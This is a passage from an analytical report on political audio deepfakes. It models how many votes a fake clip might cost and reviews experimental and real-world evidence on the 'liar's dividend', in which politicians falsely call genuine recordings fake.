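The earlier formula multiplied reach by the share of listeners who believed the clip. An experiment's average effect already includes people who didn't believe it, so multiplying by the belief rate again would count them twice. We can instead adjust for the difference between belief inside and outside the experiment:

**votes lost = reach × points lost × share of votes lost per point × (belief outside ÷ belief in experiment) × effect remaining × (1 − damage corrected)**

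Take the imaginary country with three million voters again, and assume that:

- the clip reaches one million voters
- it lowers the politician's average rating by 1.9 points, as the Warren audio did
- each point lost costs the politician the votes of 0.5% of listeners
- 30% of listeners believe the clip, compared with 44% in the Warren experiment, and the damage shrinks in proportion
- half of the effect remains on election day
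- a correction reaches 40% of listeners and repairs half of their damage, or 20% of the total.

The first three assumptions give 1,000,000 × 1.9 × 0.005 = 9,500 votes. The others reduce this:

**9,500 × (30 ÷ 44) × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 2,600 votes**

That is 0.09% of the total, or a 5,200-vote change in the gap if they all switch to the main rival.

Only the 1.9 points and the 44% come from an experiment. The 0.5% is a guess, but it is very important. Someone whose rating of a politician falls from 90 to 80 will probably still vote for them, while someone torn between two candidates might switch if their rating of one falls by a single point. The average rating doesn't show which kind of voter changed their rating.

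The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower-impact value | Votes lost | Higher-impact value | Votes lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Voters reached | 1 million | 300,000 | 780 | 2 million | 5,200 |
| Points lost | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 7,000 |
| Listeners' votes lost per point | 0.5% | 0.1% | 520 | 1% | 5,200 |
| Belief outside the experiment | 30% | 10% | 860 | 44% | 3,800 |
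| Effect left on election day | 50% | 10% | 520 | 100% | 5,200 |
| Damage corrected | 20% | 80% | 650 | 0% | 3,200 |

If we keep the 1.9 points and change the other five assumptions together, the estimate ranges from about three lost votes with the lower-impact values to 38,000 with the higher-impact values. Even a perfectly precise experiment would therefore leave the number of lost votes very uncertain. Replacing 1.9 points with 5.1 raises the highest estimate to 102,000 votes, or 3.4% of the total, which is about the smallest change that two polls of 1,000 people could detect.

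The calculation can also estimate how many votes the politician lost because of the voice itself. If a headline would have reached the same people and its effect would have faded at the same rate, the politician would have lost about 2,200 votes from the headline alone. The recording's extra 0.3 points account for only the remaining 400. If nobody would have noticed the headline, all 2,600 lost votes are due to the recording.

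### Why the laboratory figures may be wrong

Applying the effect measured in a laboratory to every recorded view of a fake probably overstates the damage. Researchers play the fake to people who might never have chosen to listen, but most phone users can scroll past a clip or stop after two seconds. Those who do listen may already dislike the politician. However, a clip from a trusted friend could have more influence than one from a researcher.

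Experiments that use invented scandals can overstate or understate the effect of a real audio deepfake. They can overstate it because researchers can choose damaging words that nobody has yet denied, and participants hear no reply from the politician or their allies. But experiments also leave out the rivals, commentators and friends who might repeat the accusation for days, which can make the measured effect too small. The risk of overstatement is greater with fictional ballot initiatives, because voters have no settled opinion to defend.

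What a fake clip says also affects whether people believe it. In a second test by Barari and colleagues, 21% of responses correctly identified as fake a clip of Hillary Clinton making an ordinary point about tax, compared with 89% for a clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Making a clip more sensational can therefore make it less believable. The Pelosi and Buma results suggest that this trade-off is weaker when the aim is to damage a reputation than when it is to make people believe the clip.

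Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of playing the recording, before the effect had time to fade. Their results may be a fair guide to the effect of a robocall on election morning, but they would greatly exaggerate the effect of the Starmer clips, which appeared nine months before Britain voted. The Slovak recording appeared two days before the vote, so an estimate between those two cases would be more suitable. Repetition could make the effect fade more slowly, and a correction could make it fade faster.

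The voices in these experiments are also out of date. Dobber and colleagues needed hours of recordings for a voice they called "acceptable but not good", and current systems can clone one from seconds of speech. Human impersonators are a poor substitute, since Groh and colleagues found imitations easier to recognise as fake than synthetic speech. Better clones should therefore make more listeners believe a fake.

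The effect on opinions may grow less than the improvement in sound would suggest. If belief in the Warren audio rose from 44% to 60% and the damage rose in proportion, the loss would increase from 1.9 points to 2.6. The increase would be smaller if much of the damage came from people who never believed the recording. In the Irish results, the paid video produced more false memories than the audio, but the audio reduced willingness to vote for Harris by more.

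## False claims that real recordings are fake

Better voice clones may also help a politician who really did say something damaging on tape, because they give listeners more reason to believe a claim that the recording is fake. Chesney and Citron predicted this effect in *Deep Fakes* and called it the liar's dividend.

### How the dividend is supposed to work

A speaker benefits from calling a real recording fake only if several things happen. The public has to know that software can copy a voice, and the speaker has to claim that the recording was made that way. Enough listeners, or the right official, then have to doubt the recording, and that doubt has to spare the speaker some consequence, such as lost votes, dismissal or prosecution.

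Public education perversely helps with the first of these steps, an effect highlighted in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell in a review of Chesney and Citron's work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns the idea into a calculation. A voter hears a recording that a detector has passed as genuine. The room for denial is the chance, from the voter's point of view, that it is fake anyway:

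**deniability = fakes that pass ÷ (fakes that pass + genuine recordings that pass)**

With the 90% detector from the earlier example, deniability is only 0.6% if the voter thinks 5% of such recordings are fake. If the voter thinks half of them are fake, it rises to 10%, and without a detector it would be 50%. A guilty politician can therefore gain by exaggerating how common fakes are.

Real voters probably don't reason like this, since Groh and colleagues' participants hardly adjusted to the share of fakes. The formula also measures doubt but not how much the politician gains from it. Some supporters will vote for a politician they think is guilty, and some opponents won't vote for one they think is innocent.

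The same work discusses digital signatures that show where a recording came from and that a forger can't copy. A signed recording would be very hard to deny, but unsigned ones would become more suspicious. Suppose there are 50 fakes and 950 genuine recordings, 900 of them signed. Fakes then make up half of the 100 unsigned recordings, compared with 5% of all recordings. This could hurt people who leak real conversations, since they may have to remove any data that would identify them.

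### Spreading doubt and rallying supporters

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, distinguish two strategies. In the first, which they call informational uncertainty, a politician can create doubt about all evidence. Bashar al-Assad did this as Syria's president when he dismissed a human rights report by saying "You can forge anything these days". In the second, which they call oppositional rallying, the politician can describe the evidence as an attack by enemies, which gives supporters a reason to unite behind the politician.

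Their example of rallying is Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, who called audio recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real. He accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a ceremony in honour of Martin Luther King. He made these claims in 2017, before voice cloning was cheap or well known. Fouts stayed in office and won another term in 2019, but some voters may have believed the tapes were real and supported him anyway.

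Casting doubt on a recording should have the most effect on independents, who have no party loyalty to guide them, while rallying support should have the most effect on the politician's own side.

### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no reply.

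Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. The table shows how much a false claim raised this score in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| How participants learned of the scandal | Experiment | Gain from spreading doubt | Gain from rallying |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
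| Text | November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text | Four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video | November 2022 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. The difference was not entirely added support, since participants could also choose a neutral answer.

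The strategies were less distinct than the theory suggests. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. Spreading doubt worked no better on independents than on members of the politician's own party.

It is also unclear whether the lies worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% after the reply that spread doubt and 35% after the rallying reply. But belief did not clearly drop in three earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question. Some participants may instead have liked that the politician fought back.

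One experiment compared alleging misinformation with a plain denial and an apology, which helps to separate the effect of the allegation from the effect of any denial. Alleging misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising and 0.06 more than a plain denial. The second difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 0.15. Politicians have always been able to say "I never said that", so modern fears about fakes may add little to an old tactic. Alternatively, plain denials may also work better now that people know how much false material exists, as Schiff and colleagues point out.

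These experiments may overstate how much a liar gains in practice. Participants read the denial immediately after the scandal, and no journalist or rival answered it. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the denial removed the gain, but this was a weak test of fact-checking because the gain was only 0.08 to begin with. Because every participant saw a scandal, the experiments don't measure how much of the original damage a lie repairs.

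### What the results imply for audio

Claims of fakery worked less well against video than against text, probably because people found it harder to believe that someone had faked a video. The difference was statistically significant for both strategies in February 2021. But some of the difference may come from the wording, since politicians in the video groups alleged a deepfake, which implies that somebody made one, while those in the text groups only had to deny a story.

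The one time a false claim of fakery worked against a real video was just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. By then, participants were also more likely to have heard of deepfakes. Only 8% had not, down from 22% in the earlier experiment. The two experiments recruited participants through different companies, which could also explain the change.

None of the five experiments used audio alone, and Schiff and colleagues leave it for later research. The dividend for audio probably lies between those for text and video, because hearing the politician's voice is stronger evidence than reading a transcript, but a recording has no picture. A muffled clip from an unknown source might be almost as easy to dismiss as text, while a clear recording from a named witness might be almost as hard to dismiss as video.

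The guess could be wrong. People in the Warren experiment believed audio and video at about the same rate, so a false denial might work as poorly against audio as it did against most of the videos. But the experiments ended in November 2022, before most voters had heard a convincing voice clone, and a false denial may be more believable today.

### A larger dividend in Germany

A newer study found a much larger effect with video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring their words. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

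| Politician | Leadership rating after apology | Leadership rating after deepfake claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phelan | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Comey | 3.01 | 4.07 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, the politician did more than a point better by falsely calling the video fake than by apologizing, a difference of about one standard deviation. That is several times the gains in the American experiments. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of lying, because the video showed only slurred speech, while an apology confirmed that the politician had been drunk. Without a group that saw no reply, we can't tell how much of the difference arose because the lie helped and how much because the apology hurt.

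The study's analysis suggests that the confession mattered a lot. The deepfake claim made people more likely to think the video was manipulated, but that belief accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point advantage, about a sixth.

Even participants who had just read Phelan's apology, in which he admitted that the video was real, were on average close to undecided about whether it had been manipulated. They rated it 4.09 on a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated", 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". Most participants were students, and none could vote for either politician, so loyal or hostile voters might react differently.

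### Palanivel Thiagarajan's two recordings

In real disputes over audio, unlike in experiments, nobody starts out knowing which recordings are genuine. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the BJP in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second clip. In it, a voice like the state finance minister Palanivel Thiagarajan's accuses members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. NDTV reported that the clip was about the son and son-in-law of the chief minister, M.K. Stalin.

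Thiagarajan called the clip fabricated and published an analysis that he said proved it. Three days after his denial, Annamalai released a clearer 56-second recording in which the voice criticises Thiagarajan's party and praises the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang" and called this recording a deepfake too (The South First, *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’*, 2023).

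Three outside teams examined both clips for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) and disagreed about the 26-second one. Reality Defender, a detection company, thought it was very likely fake because several words were missing, as if a voice converter had failed to reproduce them. Another company, DeepMedia, found it too noisy to judge. Researchers at the University of Naples compared it with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches and found that the opening matched his voice but the rest matched less well, perhaps because of the noise.

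All three teams judged the 56-second clip authentic. They noted its natural hesitations, its changes of emotion and a southern Indian accent that would have been hard to imitate with the software of the time. Thiagarajan's denial of the longer clip was probably false, but nobody has settled the dispute over the shorter one.

Chief Minister Stalin moved the finance minister to the less powerful information technology ministry within three weeks of the minister's first denial. Stalin did not publicly conclude that the recordings were real, so the move doesn't prove that they were. It does show why a survey of voters might miss the recordings' political effect. The most important listener was Stalin, who could demote a colleague without deciding whether the tape would stand up in court.

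### The Diego Spagnuolo recordings

Argentina's dispute has lasted much longer. In August 2025, recordings emerged of a voice, apparently that of Diego Spagnuolo, then head of the national disability agency (ANDIS), discussing bribery there. By the end of the month, the government had sacked him and prosecutors had about 50 recordings from the journalist Mauro Federico, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *ANDIS bribery scandal* (2025). Spagnuolo had not yet commented.

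Diego Spagnuolo first alleged AI manipulation in November 2025, after hiring a new lawyer, according to La Nación's *Qué dijo Diego Spagnuolo*. El Cronista reported that the lawyer repeated the claim when Spagnuolo appeared for questioning over an alleged fraud against the state. Someone who knows a recording is fake can usually say so within a day, so the delay of roughly three months is some evidence against him, but not strong evidence, because lawyers often tell suspects to keep quiet.

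An appeals court ordered a closer examination of where the recordings came from and whether they were authentic (La Voz de San Justo's *Andis*). Spagnuolo's defence later asked a judge to stop the examination of 58 files, but the judge refused (La Voz de San Justo's *Causa ANDIS*). The defence had a procedural objection to the files, so its request doesn't prove that it feared the result.

Examiners from the Gendarmería, a federal security force, filed their findings on 12 November 2026. They could not establish whether the voice was Spagnuolo's. They found no irregularities that pointed to AI, but could not rule it out, according to Perfil's *Causa ANDIS* (2026). They also found abrupt breaks and possible cuts.

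Only 14 of the files were suitable for the later stages of analysis. M24Digital's *Gendarmería no pudo confirmar que los audios sean de Spagnuolo* (2026) reports that these showed signs that someone had played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. The examiners' voice-comparison software was not calibrated for such copies, so they did not compare the voice with a known sample. They did hear pauses, breaths and changes of intonation typical of human speech.

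Re-recording is compatible with both sides' accounts, because a forger could do it to hide traces of editing and a genuine source could do it to hide where a file came from. Five experts from the prosecution service signed a dissent, arguing that the Gendarmería could have used other methods to compare the voices.

Some headlines greatly overstated the findings. La Prensa's *Causa ANDIS* (2026) reported that the Gendarmería had found the recordings were not authentic. El Diario Paraná's *El peritaje de Gendarmería en ANDIS no pudo confirmar la voz* (2026) more accurately noted that the examiners had not proved them false or AI-generated. A politician can benefit from this confusion because many readers will assume that an unconfirmed recording is fake.

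Spagnuolo has so far gained little from alleging AI manipulation. He had already lost his job when he made the allegation, and the investigation continues. His lawyers have asked the court to exclude the recordings, but prosecutors say they have other evidence and don't need them. If the court excludes the recordings and the case collapses, he will have gained from doubt about whether they are real, whether or not he told the truth about AI.

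### Sheikh Hasina's call and Kamala Harris's crowd

In a recorded call from July 2024, Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh's former prime minister, says she has authorised security forces to use lethal weapons against protesters. The BBC reported in July 2025 that specialists at Earshot, a non-profit that analyses audio, had found no evidence of editing and thought it highly unlikely that the speech was synthetic. The recording contained a faint hum from the electricity supply, which a crude edit would probably have disrupted. Bangladeshi police had separately matched the voice to Hasina's.

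Her party said it could not confirm that the recording was authentic and denied that it showed any unlawful intention. This response cast doubt on the recording without alleging AI fakery, so it is at most a weak example of the liar's dividend. It also did not prevent a tribunal in Dhaka from convicting her of crimes against humanity in November 2025 and sentencing her to death in her absence. She remained free because she had fled to India.

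In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at an airport near Detroit. This was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there, and journalists had filmed and photographed them from many angles. A similar claim about a recording of a private phone call would be much harder to disprove, because the call may have only two witnesses, both with reasons to lie, and no second recording.

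Trump was also attacking a rival's genuine image rather than defending himself against damaging evidence, so any benefit would have come from making Harris look unpopular and dishonest. The case shows that a politician may call something fake even when the proof against the claim is overwhelming, perhaps because the audience is supporters who won't check.

### False, true and unresolved denials

A claim that a recording is fake is false only if the recording is genuine. When the evidence can't show whether it is genuine, the dispute is unresolved, and calling it a case of the liar's dividend assumes that the speaker lied. The next table applies this distinction to voice recordings.

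| Recording | Who disputed it | What examiners found | Kind of denial | What happened to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouts | Fouts | Experts confirmed it was real | False | Stayed in office |
| Thiagarajan, 56 seconds | Thiagarajan | Three teams judged it authentic | Probably false | Moved to a lesser ministry |
| Thiagarajan, 26 seconds | Thiagarajan | Teams disagreed | Unresolved | Same |
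| Spagnuolo | Spagnuolo and his lawyer | Voice not identified; AI neither found nor ruled out | Unresolved | Already sacked; still under investigation |
| Hasina | Her party, without alleging AI | No sign of editing; voice matched | Refusal to confirm a real recording | Convicted in her absence |
| Khan | Khan | Police called it artificial | True | Suffered online abuse |

Fouts is the only one who made a false denial and clearly kept his position, and fears about AI did not help him. Thiagarajan might have lost his cabinet place altogether if he had admitted everything, but there is no way to know.

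Voters who reject a guilty politician's claim that a genuine video is fake may also reject the same claim from an innocent politician targeted by a convincing fake. Schiff and colleagues therefore warn that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" either. Unless voters can tell true denials from false ones, any increase in their willingness to accept denials would help liars as well as innocent politicians such as Khan.

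### Distrust without a liar

People can doubt a real recording even if the speaker hasn't denied that it is real. In May 2023, amid rumours that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of Sudan's paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, was dead, an audio message appeared on his account. Social media users wondered whether AI had produced it. Rest of World reported that forensic specialists found it very likely authentic. Dagalo wanted people to believe the recording, so their doubt harmed him.

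According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, was a deepfake helped to spur a failed military coup. The video, from the end of 2018, was meant to show that he was healthy after months of illness. His illness and long absence gave the soldiers enough reason to doubt that he could govern, so it is hard to know how much the deepfake allegation contributed to the coup.

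Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick ran the best-known experiment on general distrust, which they published in 2020 as *Deepfakes and Disinformation*. They showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Some versions hid that the video was fake, and another revealed it. Few people were fooled. People who weren't told it was fake were no more likely to be deceived than those who were, but they were more likely to be unsure whether the video was real. Those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media.

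This supports the idea that deepfakes can do harm by confusing people who don't believe them. The evidence that uncertainty lowers trust in news is weaker than the evidence that the videos cause uncertainty, because the researchers randomly assigned which videos people saw but not how uncertain they felt. People who already distrust the news may be quicker to suspect a video.

Grohmann and colleagues found that the people who most suspected the genuine videos also trusted the media least, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). But reading a politician's claim that a video was a deepfake, compared with reading an apology, had no clear effect on trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues likewise found no effect on trust in the four experiments that compared a false claim with silence. They found that trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but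 this may be because an apology confirms that journalists got the story right.

A single false denial therefore seems to have little effect on general trust. Both sets of experiments measured trust straight after one denial. Trust was already low, with only 23% to 33% of the Americans in the comparison groups trusting the media. Years of such denials might have more effect. Müller's finding that listeners recognised fewer genuine clips in 2026 than in 2021 is consistent with a slow loss of confidence, although the two tests used different clips.

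### Is the dividend better supported than persuasion by fakes?

There is good evidence for the liar's dividend when people read about a scandal. False claims of misinformation raised support for the politicians who made them in seven of eight tests across four large experiments. Few findings about how well fakes persuade people have been repeated so often with the same method.

The evidence that politicians benefit from falsely calling real recordings fake is no stronger than the evidence for direct persuasion. Schiff and colleagues found a gain in only one of four tests with video, and the large German effect depends on a comparison with an apology. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) reported an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and reduced people's intention to vote for the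 politician. Text-only fakes did not, while cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes.

The effects of fakes can be compared only roughly with the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gets from falsely calling real evidence fake. If ratings of Elizabeth Warren had a standard deviation of 30 points, the fake video's 4.5-point effect would be 0.15 standard deviations and the fake audio's 1.9-point effect would be 0.06. The liar's dividend for text is larger than either, at about 0.2 standard deviations. For video it was mostly indistinguishable from zero, and there is no figure for audio.

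Fake recordings and false denials of real ones partly work against each other. The more a listener suspects that any voice might be a clone, the harder it is to fool them with a fake and the easier it is to reassure them with a false denial. If public trust in recordings continues to fall, fakes should become somewhat less effective and false denials somewhat more so. Predictions that both effects will grow without limit are therefore hard to reconcile, though partisans could easily believe every recording of the other side and none of their own.

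There is no clear evidence that a fake recording has changed who won a national election, or that any politician in the disputes above kept power by blaming AI.

### What a count of false denials would need

To count false denials, researchers have to establish that each recording is genuine, because a news search for politicians who blame AI will also find some who are right. Proving that a recording is genuine is often harder than casting doubt on it. The strongest proof would be the original file, the device that made it, a witness to the conversation or an admission by the speaker.

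Forensic reports often cannot prove whether a recording is fake. Graudio Forensics' *Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio* (2026) estimated a 72% probability that a recorded conversation contained synthetic speech, partly because the speakers did not hesitate or change pace. It also states that a conclusive finding was impossible without the original files and the recorder.

Fact-checkers have similar trouble. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 of Full Fact's articles about suspected AI content from January 2025 to March 2026. Full Fact reached an unequivocal verdict of AI involvement in only 33 of them, and a verdict of "almost certainly" or similar in another 13. The articles covered more than audio, but they suggest that anyone compiling a database with only two labels, real and fake, would often have to guess.

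Suppose researchers found 100 claims that a recording was fake, and proved 40 of them true and 15 false. The other 45 would be unresolved, so false claims could make up anywhere from 15% to 60% of the total. Excluding the unresolved cases would give 27%, but would leave out the most successful liars, whose recordings nobody managed to authenticate.

Even a perfect count would show only how often politicians make these false claims. To find out whether the claims work, researchers would have to compare these politicians with others who admitted that damaging recordings were real or said nothing, and see how many in each group kept their jobs or their votes. The groups would differ in other ways, because politicians are more likely to deny a muffled clip than a clear one with witnesses, so researchers would have to match cases by recording quality, the seriousness of the scandal and the safety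 of the politician's seat. To attribute any increase to AI, they would also need figures from before voice cloning became cheap, when Fouts and others were already calling their tapes fake.
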